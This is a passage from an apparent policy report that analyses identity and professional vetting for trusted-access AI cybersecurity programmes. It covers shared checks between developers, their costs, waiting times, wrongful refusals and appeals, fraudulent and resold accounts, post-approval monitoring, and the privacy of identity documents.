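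Developers may resist giving that much detail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value when participants fear what it may expose. A developer may not want rivals to know how it caught someone, or that it took six months to do so. But if it shares only a name, the others cannot recognise a mistake.

### Three designs for sharing

| Design | What developers share | What each developer still checks | Main weakness |
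|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Proof of who a person or company is | Skill, purpose, account security, access tier | Leaves the slowest reviews in place |
| Identity and professional status | The same, plus dated facts such as an accreditation or current employer | Purpose, account security, access tier | Depends on good issuers and leaves out people without formal status |
| Full mutual recognition | The approval itself | Behaviour after approval | The most lenient developer sets the standard for all |

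Identity sharing would be the easiest to start, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI already use the same identity company for organisations. It would also create fewer copies of people's documents. But it would save the five-person testing firm very little time, because the firm's passport checks take minutes, while Anthropic aims to review a Red Team application in two weeks.

The second design helps with that review. The firm could present signed statements that it has traded for more than a year and employs two certified testers, along with the dates when the issuers checked these facts. Anthropic would still ask how the firm protects its accounts. OpenAI could accept all the statements and still refuse, because Daybreak doesn't allow client work.

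This seems the best of the three for most professional access. It could start small, because some of the issuers already exist. Anthropic's reviewers accept links to certification directories and public registries, and the bodies that run these could sign their entries so that software could check them. Independent researchers would still need a way to qualify based on their own work, or the credential would further favor established firms.

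Under full mutual recognition, Anthropic's approval would also give the firm access to Daybreak Red. OpenAI would have to accept a firm that its own rules exclude, and Anthropic would have to accept approvals whose criteria it can't see. Applicants would soon learn which developer was easiest to convince. Mutual recognition could work only if developers had common tiers, published evidence requirements and audits of each other's decisions, none of which they have now.

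A limited form of recognition might still be worth trying. A developer could give 30 days of access to its lowest tier to applicants whom another developer had approved for a high tier, while it completed its own review. An in-house red team with Anthropic's Red Team Access could then get OpenAI's Daybreak Blue on the day it applied, and OpenAI would still decide for itself whether to grant Daybreak Red.

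## Estimating the costs and who bears them

Whether sharing checks between developers saves more than it costs depends on what makes a check expensive. A computer can compare a passport with a face for a dollar or two. Staff time and the time applicants spend waiting for a decision cost far more.

| Who pays | Costs at the start | Costs that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Building the scheme, checking applicants | Monitoring, support, lost customers |
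| Applicant | Certificates, security keys, changes to systems, waiting | Paid plan, replacement keys, renewals |
| Everyone else | Delays to protective work | Less choice, if small developers can't afford a scheme |

### What a developer pays

Automated identity checks are cheap. The payments company Stripe charged $1.50 in August 2026 to verify an identity document and match it with a selfie, according to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*. Looking up a US Social Security number cost another $0.50, and the first 50 checks were free. Didit, a competitor, advertised a complete check for $0.33 in November. These are list prices, and a large developer could probably negotiate lower ones.

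The developer usually also pays for applicants who fail. Stripe charges for each completed check, whether or not it verifies the person. At $1.50 per check, a thousand fake applications would cost a developer $1,500, which is a nuisance but hardly a serious threat.

Staff review is much more expensive. If a reviewer who understands penetration testing costs $100 an hour and spends just under three hours on an application, the review costs about $290, nearly 200 times what Stripe charges to check a document and a selfie.

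After approval, the developer has to pay for monitoring. Banks' costs give some idea of how this money is spent. In September 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a study of 11 banks' compliance costs in 2018. On average, about a quarter of these costs went on suspicious activity reports, and most of that paid for monitoring and investigation rather than writing the reports. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and reported nine.

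The average cost of a report ranged from about $300 at one bank to nearly $18,000 at another. The cheapest reports mostly concerned customers who had split up cash deposits, and each took less than two hours. At the bank with the highest average cost, staff spent about 80 hours on each of two suspected frauds against older customers.

An AI developer already runs classifiers on everyone's requests, so the extra cost of an approved user is mainly the time people spend on flagged cases. Deciding whether an exploit was part of an authorised test may require calling the client and reading the contract. The time needed is probably closer to that for the 80-hour fraud investigation than to that for the split deposits.

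A developer can also lose sales if its check is difficult. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that access to the programme was the only reason they hadn't yet switched to one of OpenAI's larger coding plans. One complaint can't show how common such losses are, but a developer that counts only its compliance budget will miss them.

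### Why estimates of the cost differ

The US Commerce Department estimated the total annualised cost of its 2024 proposal on cloud customers at between $270,672 and $171.7 million (Federal Register, 2024). The range is wide largely because the Department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate counted a core group of cloud providers, while the high one also included companies that resell their services.

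The Department estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the records would take 20 minutes of staff time. It expected each company to spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule, developing a programme and implementing it. Updating the programme and certifying it to the government would take another 91 hours a year.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and other mostly small and medium-sized companies, told the Department that its figure of $39 per check was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. In that survey, a single review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

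These sources all had a reason to skew their figures. Fenergo sells software to make reviews cheaper, the coalition opposed the rule, and the Department wanted its proposal to look affordable.

GAO, which had less at stake, found that the 11 banks spent an average of $15 on due diligence for each new account, with individual banks ranging from $5 to $44. Staff needed about 30 minutes for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account. GAO chose the banks to show a variety of sizes and types, so the results don't represent all US banks. The Department's $39 estimate falls within the range GAO found.

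Fenergo's figures probably describe a different kind of work. Nearly all the banks in its survey had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff on customer checks, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most eight reviews per employee per month, which suggests checks on large companies with complicated ownership rather than on people opening current accounts.

The coalition has a better case on set-up costs. At the hourly rate implied by $39 for 20 minutes, the Department's 274 hours would cost about $32,000. A company that has never handled identity documents would have to choose a verification company, rebuild its sign-up process and store sensitive records securely for years. $32,000 seems unlikely to pay for all this, although the coalition's $1 million is a single unnamed member's estimate.

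The banks' estimate of $15 may be too high for the lowest tier of AI access. A bug hunter sends a passport photograph, a selfie and a paragraph about her work, and software can do most of the checking. Banks must also collect information that an AI developer may not need, such as a tax number and the activity the customer expects on the account.

For higher tiers, $15 is much too low. It pays for about half an hour of work by someone who costs the bank roughly $30 an hour. Bank staff don't have to judge whether a redacted penetration test report is genuine, and people who can do so cost more. GAO also left ongoing monitoring out of its cost per account where it could.

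### What applicants pay

In July 2026, Anthropic described its Cyber Verification Program as free, but individuals need a paid plan to apply, as they do at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, Pro subscribers in October also had to buy usage credits to use Mythos 5.1. An approved user could therefore still find the strongest model too expensive for everyday work.

Individuals applying to OpenAI also need at least one physical security key. *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational*, on the small website Clauday, reports that a pair made for OpenAI's users costs $68, half the retail price. That price dates from the launch of the stricter account security in spring. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* confirms the discounted pair but gives no price. If Clauday is right, a single key at full price costs about as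 much as the discounted pair, so a spare adds almost nothing to the cost.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that the keys may be unavailable in some countries, whatever their price. People with limited dexterity or vision may also struggle to use them. Companies that adopt the keys have to send them to staff and replace lost ones, which can cost more than the keys themselves.

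A professional certificate costs more. OSCP, one of the certificates that Anthropic accepts from smaller testing firms, usually costs well over $1,000 with its training course. Many testers already have one because their clients ask for it, so the AI programme accounts for only part of this cost.

For an organisation, the main expense is likely to be changing its systems. Besides setting up single sign-on for Daybreak Red, some companies have to create a new API project, issue new API keys and update every program that uses the old ones, because OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in a customer's default project. If the move to a new project takes a water company's engineer three days at $600 a day, it costs $1,800, the price of 26 pairs of security keys.

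Single sign-on and better control of keys also protect the water company against attacks unrelated to AI, so the full $1,800 overstates the cost of the check.

OpenAI offers to subsidise some of the users who can least afford its models. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply through its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Applying doesn't guarantee credits or model access, and the form gives no timetable, so a small charity can't rely on the subsidy when planning.

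### Separate and shared checks compared

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a shared check would save money. Suppose 10,000 applicants each apply to three developers, and a check costs $60. If each developer runs its own checks, together they run 30,000 and spend $1.8 million.

If each applicant instead goes through one shared check, the checks cost $600,000. Each developer still spends $10 per applicant to confirm the result and make its own decision, which adds $300,000. The total is $900,000, half the cost of separate checks.

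More generally, let *k* be the number of developers each applicant applies to, *c* the cost of a full check and *a* the cost of accepting a shared one. Separate checks cost *kc* per applicant and a shared check costs *c* + *ka*. The saving per applicant is:

(*k* − 1)*c* − *ka*

With the numbers above, the shared check saves $120 − $30 = $90 per applicant, or $900,000 for all 10,000. But the body that runs it has its own costs, such as management, audits, appeals and insurance. If these exceed $900,000, separate checks are cheaper. Six employees who cost $150,000 each would use up the saving.

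The result depends heavily on the share of applications that a person has to read. The $60 could come from a $2 automated check on every applicant and a $290 manual review of one in five. Only that share changes in the next table.

| Share needing manual review | Cost of one check | Separate checks | Shared check | Saving before the shared body's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 | $60,000 | $320,000 | None; sharing costs $260,000 more |
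| 5% | $16.50 | $495,000 | $465,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $31 | $930,000 | $610,000 | $320,000 |
| 20% | $60 | $1,800,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 40% | $118 | $3,540,000 | $1,480,000 | $2,060,000 |

When checks are fully automated, accepting someone else's check costs more than running a new one. So a shared scheme that only confirmed identities wouldn't save developers any money.

Doubling the price of the automated check from $2 to $4 increases the saving by only $40,000, while doubling the cost of acceptance from $10 to $20 reduces it by $300,000. The saving also depends heavily on how many developers each applicant applies to. If each applies to two instead of three, the saving falls to $400,000, and if each applies to only one, sharing loses $100,000.

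The share of manual reviews probably matters most in practice because it could range from a few percent for a tier like Defense Access to 100 percent for Red Team Access. At 100 percent, the saving would be more than $5 million.

However, these savings depend on developers trusting the shared review. If each developer repeats half of the manual reviews, its average cost of acceptance rises from $10 to $39, and the saving in the original example falls from $900,000 to $30,000. The applications that cost the most to review are also the ones developers will be most reluctant to leave to someone else. A shared scheme should therefore start with facts that developers have little reason to check again, such as whether a firm's accreditation is current.

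### What waiting costs

When applicants wait for days, staff review accounts for nearly all of the delay. An automated identity decision takes six seconds on average, according to Veriff's *Plans & Pricing*. Veriff sells these checks and may understate the time, but even ten minutes would be a small fraction of the wait.

In July 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. In early October the target was seven business days. By early December the target was back to two days for Defense Access, while Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target. OpenAI sets no target, so its customers can't tell whether an application is late.

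Attackers can move faster than this. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation of a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. It also predates the strongest AI models, so attackers may well be faster now.

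A defender who got an answer in two days would have three days left before the average attack of 2023. If the answer took seven business days, which is at least nine calendar days, it would come after the attack. Access through an outside cloud service takes about five more business days, so a Red Team customer who uses Mythos that way would wait about three weeks even if Anthropic met its target.

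This comparison makes the delay look worse than it usually is. An organisation applies once and then keeps its access, so it doesn't have to wait again each time someone discovers a flaw. Much protective work also doesn't require approval. Anthropic lets everyone use its public models to fix known problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts. Malware analysis and confirming that an exploit works are the tasks most likely to be blocked.

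The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, which suggests that keeping good defenders out for months would do real harm. But experts consider repair the main bottleneck, as Todd reported that month in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, so a company with 500 unfixed flaws loses little if it finds the next ten a week later.

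Delay is most harmful during an attack. A hospital whose computers are being encrypted needs to analyse the malicious software that night. A developer could keep a reviewer on call for such cases and grant a few days of closely monitored access after calling the hospital on a published number and checking its identity. Attackers would try to abuse this route, so it should cover only defensive work.

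For applicants, the size of the queue matters more than the time it takes to read one application. Suppose 100 firms apply each week and the reviewers can handle 90. After 20 weeks, 200 firms are waiting, and a new applicant has to wait more than two weeks before anyone opens its file. An average of 100 firms were waiting during those 20 weeks, for a total of 2,000 weeks of waiting. If each week costs a firm $1,000 in lost productivity, the queue has cost applicants $2 million.

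One more reviewer, handling about 12 applications a week at just under three hours each, could have prevented the queue. Twenty weeks of this work, at 35 hours a week and $100 an hour, costs $70,000. These numbers are invented, but even if each week of waiting cost a firm only $50, the total cost of waiting would be more than the cost of the reviewer.

The developer pays for reviewers, but applicants are the ones who wait when there are too few, so the developer has too little reason to hire more. Publishing actual decision times would help, because customers could then compare developers on speed. A published target is less useful if the developer keeps missing it.

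### Do checks favour large developers?

Small companies often complain that compliance costs protect their larger competitors, and GAO's study gives this some support. Compliance accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in the study and about 0.6 percent at the three largest.

The two smallest banks spent $7 and $8 on due diligence for each new account, while the largest spent $44. The small banks were still at a disadvantage because a bank needs training, independent testing and someone in charge of compliance even if it opens fewer than 200 accounts a year.

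An AI developer would have the same problem. A scheme that costs $1 million to set up and lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before anyone checks an applicant. That is $10 per applicant for a developer with 20,000 applicants a year, but $1,000 for one with 200, which is more than three times the cost of a careful manual review.

Requiring checks only for the riskiest capabilities would address the cost problem for most developers. A start-up whose model writes marketing copy would need no scheme, and a company that can afford to train one of the world's strongest models can also afford $1 million to check its users. But this would not help a small company that adapts an open-weight model to find software flaws, or a university laboratory that hosts a tool for designing viruses, because both may have a dangerous product and very little money.

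The Commerce Department decided against exempting small firms from its cloud rule because attackers could use the exempt firms to reach everyone else. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, so any exemption should depend on what the model can do.

The other reply is that small developers can buy the checks as a service, as they already can for identity. A laboratory that checked 40 new users a year would pay Stripe $60 a year after its first 50 free checks. But it would still need someone to judge whether a stranger's virus research was legitimate and someone to watch what approved users did, and that work would cost more than checking identity.

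A shared body could partly answer the objection by taking over more of the first job. If connecting to it cost a small developer $50,000 instead of $1 million, the set-up cost in the example above would fall from $1,000 to $50 per applicant. Monitoring is harder to share because the requests are on the developer's own systems and its customers may not want an outside company to read them.

Checks can also distort competition among the developers' customers. In October 2026, Anthropic was accepting applications from companies whose staff used approved models to do security work for clients. It wasn't yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build such a model into a product, such as a code scanner. Anthropic already offered its own scanner, Claude Security, which ran Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons to start with its own product, but a start-up selling a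 competing scanner had to wait without being given a date. A developer that sells a product using restricted capabilities should at least publish when and how competitors can apply.

A developer may also decide that small customers aren't worth the cost of a check. GAO found that the banks it studied generally didn't charge customers directly for compliance, but limited access to some riskier products and services. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) describes an earlier survey in which 40 of 86 banks with money transmitter customers said they had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. A common reason was that compliance costs had made these customers unprofitable. Banks later gave GAO a similar explanation for limiting services to nonprofits that send money to high-risk countries.

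A bug hunter who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, less than the cost of one $290 review. A developer could lose money on her even if she caused no trouble. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep individuals out of their higher tiers. An application fee would remove that reason, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software might not be able to afford it. Developers could charge companies the full cost of a review and waive the fee for people whose work protects others. OpenAI's credits are meant for largely the same people.

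## Finding wrongful refusals, false approvals and exposed identity data

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 20 of them are malicious. The developer's check refuses 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the honest ones. It therefore refuses 18 malicious applicants and about 200 honest ones, and approves two malicious applicants. About 92 percent of the refusals are wrong, even though the developer decides about 98 percent of all applications correctly.

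This happens because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. The result depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious, which no developer knows.

| Malicious applicants among 10,000 | Attackers stopped | Honest people refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 200 | 99% |
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 92% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 17% |

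Most people who appeal will be honest unless attackers make up a large share of applicants. In the original example, if all 18 refused attackers appeal and only half of the refused honest applicants do, 85 percent of the appeals still come from honest applicants.

Appeals also let some attackers in. Suppose all 218 refused applicants appeal, and the reviewer approves 90 percent of the honest ones and 10 percent of the attackers. About 180 honest people and two more attackers would gain access. If a wrongful refusal costs someone $2,000 in lost work and each review costs $290, the appeals are worth their cost unless each extra attacker causes more than about $165,000 of damage. Appeals are probably worthwhile for a tier whose safeguards still block the most dangerous work. They may not be for the riskiest tier, so a reviewer there should ask for new evidence instead of rereading the file.

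### How honest people get refused

As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI support staff can't override a refusal from the cybersecurity programme or tell the applicant which checks led to it.

Some honest people can't get access, no matter what evidence they have. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its help page doesn't list the excluded regions. OpenAI also refuses anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18. An age limit is easy to apply, but it excludes teenagers who already find and report flaws.

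Anthropic gives someone who fails its identity check several more attempts, after which they can ask for help through a form, according to its instructions from late August. If Anthropic bans an account after verification, the user can appeal through a form and its Safeguards team will investigate. In June, Anthropic told banned users that they had to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, but it had dropped that instruction by August.

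The Cyber Verification Program makes applicants wait seven days before submitting a new application, which is harder on honest people. For example, an applicant who sent a broken link has to wait a week to correct a mistake that takes a minute to fix.

The wait is also a weak defence against attackers. If each attempt by an impostor has an independent 10 percent chance of success, he has a 41 percent chance of getting in within five attempts, which take only about a month. The developer would do better to let honest applicants correct small defects immediately and to compare each new application with the person's earlier ones.

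Document rules cause a different kind of wrongful refusal because they affect the same people every time. Anthropic rejects scans, digital licences, temporary paper IDs, damaged documents and IDs without a photograph. A driver waiting for a replacement licence may have only a temporary paper one. People with no other document will be refused however many times they try, even if the overall error rate is only 2 percent.

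A refusal described in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* is harder to explain. A security researcher at a large company wrote that Persona had verified their identity, but OpenAI still turned them down with a message that their identity couldn't be verified "or your account is ineligible at this time". The researcher said that Anthropic had approved them immediately, and that a colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's programme after several tries on different devices.

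An OpenAI representative replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals, although the user said the application page had told them to try again. The user tried four or five times, and suspected that an earlier application, made by mistake through the route for organisations, had caused the problem.

This is a single report, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it didn't disclose. But the user couldn't tell whether the problem was their passport, their account or a software fault, and the support staff who replied couldn't change the result.

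### What a fair appeal would involve

An applicant needs to know roughly why the developer refused her. The message in the forum case combined two different problems. The developer could instead choose from a short list of reasons, such as an unreadable document, a mismatched name, the wrong account type, an excluded region or too little evidence of professional work.

Developers have some reason to worry that explaining refusals will help impostors. If a reviewer suspects that a client reference is fake, telling the applicant why would teach him to write a better one. The developer can instead say only that it couldn't confirm the professional evidence, and keep the details for whoever hears the appeal. Explaining most other refusals reveals nothing new, because the developer already publishes its rules on documents and accounts.

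The appeal should go to a person who didn't make the first decision, can see the whole file and can change the result. A conversation with support staff counts as an appeal only if they can change the result.

Appeals should also have a deadline. Anthropic's targets for new applications, two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, would be reasonable limits for appeals, which take less work because most of the file is already there. A developer that often misses the deadline needs more reviewers or a less sensitive check.

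EU law may already require some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, it often gives the person a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A tester who loses paid work after an automated refusal could make a similar argument, but it is unsettled whether losing access to an AI model is a significant enough effect.

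The developer can also use appeals to find its own mistakes. If reviewers overturn most refusals that involve one country's identity card, the software probably reads that card badly. Some people give up without appealing, so the developer should also have an experienced reviewer decide a random sample of refusals again each month. If 80 of 100 sampled refusals involved honest people, the developer can estimate that about 80% of all refusals that month did too, which it could not work out from complaints alone.

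Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives error rates on its programme pages. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless biology questions. Developers could publish the number of appeals, the share that succeed and the usual waiting time in the same place.

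### An experiment on whether firms check identity

False approvals are harder to count than wrongful refusals because a successful impostor doesn't complain. The most thorough public test of identity rules comes from the trade in shell companies, which do no real business and can hide who controls money or property.

International rules require authorities to be able to find the real owner of any company. In practice, this depends on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies, asking their customers for proof of identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games*, inventing 21 consultants and emailing 7,466 requests to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which documents the provider needed.

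The researchers randomly chose which email each provider received, so a clear difference in the replies is evidence that the content of the email caused it. Some emails came from an ordinary, low-risk customer. Others contained signs of corruption, such as a customer from a high-corruption country who worked in government procurement, or hints of terrorist financing. Some mentioned the identity rules and the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money to skip the rules.

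Among the providers that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The providers also responded poorly to warning signs. They replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those that replied were less likely to demand certified documents than with ordinary customers. Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering them money to ignore the rules made them ask for certified documents much less often.

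*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021, with 5,400 more requests to a larger pool of providers. Many countries had tightened their rules since the first round, but the initial results showed no improvement and possibly a decline.

The true rate of false approvals could be higher or lower than these percentages suggest. The percentages count only replies, and a provider may have screened out a suspicious email by ignoring it, though Findley and colleagues think this explains only a small minority of the non-replies. The experiment also recorded which documents a provider asked for, but not whether it would have noticed a forged one.

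AI developers' automated systems ask every applicant for a document, so developers are unlikely to repeat the providers' most basic failure of not asking for one. But the experiment is relevant to their business checks, which rely partly on company registration. If people can obtain companies without showing who they are, a registration number is weak evidence of who is behind a company. Developers could also repeat the providers' other mistake of treating suspicious applications like ordinary ones.

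The most useful result may be that providers in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for documents. According to Findley and colleagues, a system that works has licences, a legal duty to collect the documents, audits and penalties. Publishing a rule without checking compliance seems to achieve much less.

A developer could run a similar test on itself by hiring people to apply with invented companies, job histories and references. Using forged passports would be illegal, so the test would mainly cover the legitimacy check. If the developer rejects all of 100 false applications, its true rate of false approvals could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 20 applications, it could be as high as about 14 percent.

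### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed the accounts to three Chinese AI companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

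Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. When a programme gives researchers easier terms, those terms also attract impostors.

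These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. They also date from before it began asking some ordinary users for identification that spring, so they don't show how often an identity check fails. They are better evidence that bans achieve little when accounts are cheap to replace. If a reseller loses 500 accounts a week and a new one costs $5, replacing them costs $2,500 a week. If each new account needs a real person's document and matching face, and this raises the price to $200, replacing them costs $100,000 a week. Some resellers would still pay, but fewer of their customers could afford the higher prices that followed.

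By November 2026, resold access had also become a concern in cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The centre had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, originally for red teams, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attacks had risen across several sectors.

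Martin's report doesn't separate open models from resold access, which matters because an identity check can make resale harder but can't stop an attacker from running a model on his own computer. The resold accounts may also have been ordinary ones with the usual safeguards. The buyer of a resold Red Team Access account would get its relaxed safeguards too.

Both developers forbid this, but they can enforce the ban only if they can detect breaches. Anthropic treats serving customers without its explicit approval as grounds for removal from the programme.

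### What a provider can watch after approval

Anthropic's February findings give a good idea of what resale and copying look like to a provider. Accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt, harmless by itself, tens of thousands of times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

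The table adds two signals that would matter more for an individual approved user.

| Signal | What may be wrong | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share a payment method and send requests in step | One operator runs them all | A company pays for several teams |
| Huge numbers of similar requests concern one narrow skill | Someone is copying the model | A customer is testing its own product |
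| An individual's account is active day and night from several countries | The user has shared or sold access | She is travelling or runs an automated agent |
| Requests don't fit the work in the application | The application was false, or a thief has the account | The user has a new client |

None of these signals proves misuse. In the earlier example, the developer approved 9,782 people, including two attackers. If monitoring flags 80 percent of attackers and 1 percent of honest users in a month, reviewers will see about 98 honest users and one or two attackers, so automatic bans would mostly hit honest users. Spending an hour on each case would take a reviewer about 100 hours a month, which is manageable. The reviewer can often settle a case by asking the user which test she is working on and who authorised it.

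The developer needs both monitoring and identity checks. If it only verifies the two attackers' passports, it won't know that they are attacking anyone. Monitoring lets it notice the attack and close the account, but an attacker whose identity was never checked can open another.

A verified identity also gives the developer someone to hold responsible. The developer can report misuse to the user's employer or the police, so a professional has more to lose than someone with a disposable account. But if a thief is using the account, the verified identity is the owner's, and the threat of a report means little to an attacker whom no police force will arrest. Reports also follow misuse, so they can't stop the first attack.

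The GovAI report recommends that developers compensate with other oversight when they relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers. It also points out that current evaluations of biological safeguards focus on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Outsiders can therefore compare how often two models refuse dangerous questions more easily than how well two developers screen and monitor the people they exempt.

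### Who holds the identity documents

When someone verifies their identity with Anthropic, Persona collects and stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself.

Anthropic's privacy policy also covers facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. These templates need particular care because people can't replace their faces as they can a stolen passport.

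Anthropic says it doesn't train models on verification data or share it for marketing, but will hand it over if the law requires. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but in June 2026 its contract also let Persona use the data to improve Persona's own fraud prevention. By late August, Anthropic described the permitted purpose as providing and supporting "verification and fraud prevention", and referred to its partners in the plural. Users can't easily tell whether Persona may still use their documents to improve its products.

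Anthropic doesn't give a retention period on its help page, so users who want to know how many days their data is kept have to ask. In June it wrote that Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but it didn't specify those limits, and the August version leaves out the sentence about deletion. Persona tells users that they can request deletion and that the business behind the check decides what it requires.

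In October 2025, the messaging platform Discord announced that someone had gained access to user data through an outside customer support company. Discord estimated that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed, which users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age.

That breach didn't involve Persona, but appeals can create the same risk. An identity company may protect its main database well while its client's support staff collect passport photographs by email. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect because its reviewers look at the original record without copying it. A developer should also tell users not to attach documents to help requests, and delete any that arrive.

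Deleting identity documents sooner limits the damage from a breach. If a developer checks 20,000 people a year and keeps their documents for three years, a thief could take 60,000 people's documents. Deleting them after 60 days would reduce that to about 3,300. The developer could keep the name, result and date of each check, and delete the images once the time for an appeal has passed.

Deletion prevents the developer from comparing a new applicant's face with those of people it has banned. The developer could make an exception for confirmed impostors and give each exception an end date. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, goes further and argues for designing checks so that outside companies receive or store as little identity data as possible. The selective disclosure described earlier would help.

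Trusted access programmes hold other sensitive records besides identity documents. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their requests so it can review suspicious activity. A security team's requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A thief who got both sets of records would know what the flaws were and who was working on them, which is a good reason to store the two sets separately and let very few people connect them.

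### The case for anonymous access

Many honest people have good reasons to use an AI model without giving their name. Someone may want to ask about an illness, an abusive partner or a crime at work. A journalist may need to protect a source. Some security researchers report flaws under a pseudonym because companies have threatened to sue people who found them. If the provider knows who these people are, a court order or a data breach can reveal what they asked, and some will stop asking.

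Others have no suitable document. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people lack official proof of identity. Many more have reason to fear what their government would do with a record of their questions.

Users also objected when Anthropic introduced its checks. Biometric Update reported complaints about Persona's investors, which include Founders Fund, a firm co-founded by Peter Thiel that has also invested in Anthropic. Discord users had raised the same concern earlier, when Discord tried Persona's age checks. Persona's chief operating officer said then that Thiel had no role in the company's operations or decisions. Her statement addresses the worry about his influence, but not the more general worry that users have to trust a company they didn't choose.

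The usual answer to the privacy objection is that developers can limit checks to a few capabilities. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work in biology by sorting questions into three groups. The model would refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, for all general users. It would answer questions about subjects such as general methods of virus engineering only for verified researchers. It would answer all other questions for anyone, including basic ones about risky topics.

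Only people asking questions in the middle group, and a few biosecurity specialists who test what models can still do, would have to identify themselves. A student revising for a biology exam would never be asked for her passport. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test questions across the three groups, so a developer can check whether its model separates the groups roughly correctly.

Marshall and colleagues describe the dangerous knowledge as a tiny fraction of biology. This is surely right, but they illustrate the claim without measuring it. They also acknowledge that there is currently no sharp boundary around this knowledge, and a developer worried about a disaster will tend to draw the line cautiously. If its classifier mistakes ordinary virology for virus engineering, many more people will have to choose between keeping their privacy and getting an answer.

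The reply also depends on developers keeping checks narrow after they have built the systems to run them. In spring 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's identity checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. But Anthropic's own description also covers certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and "other safety and compliance measures", so users can't tell from these statements whether their next question will require a passport.

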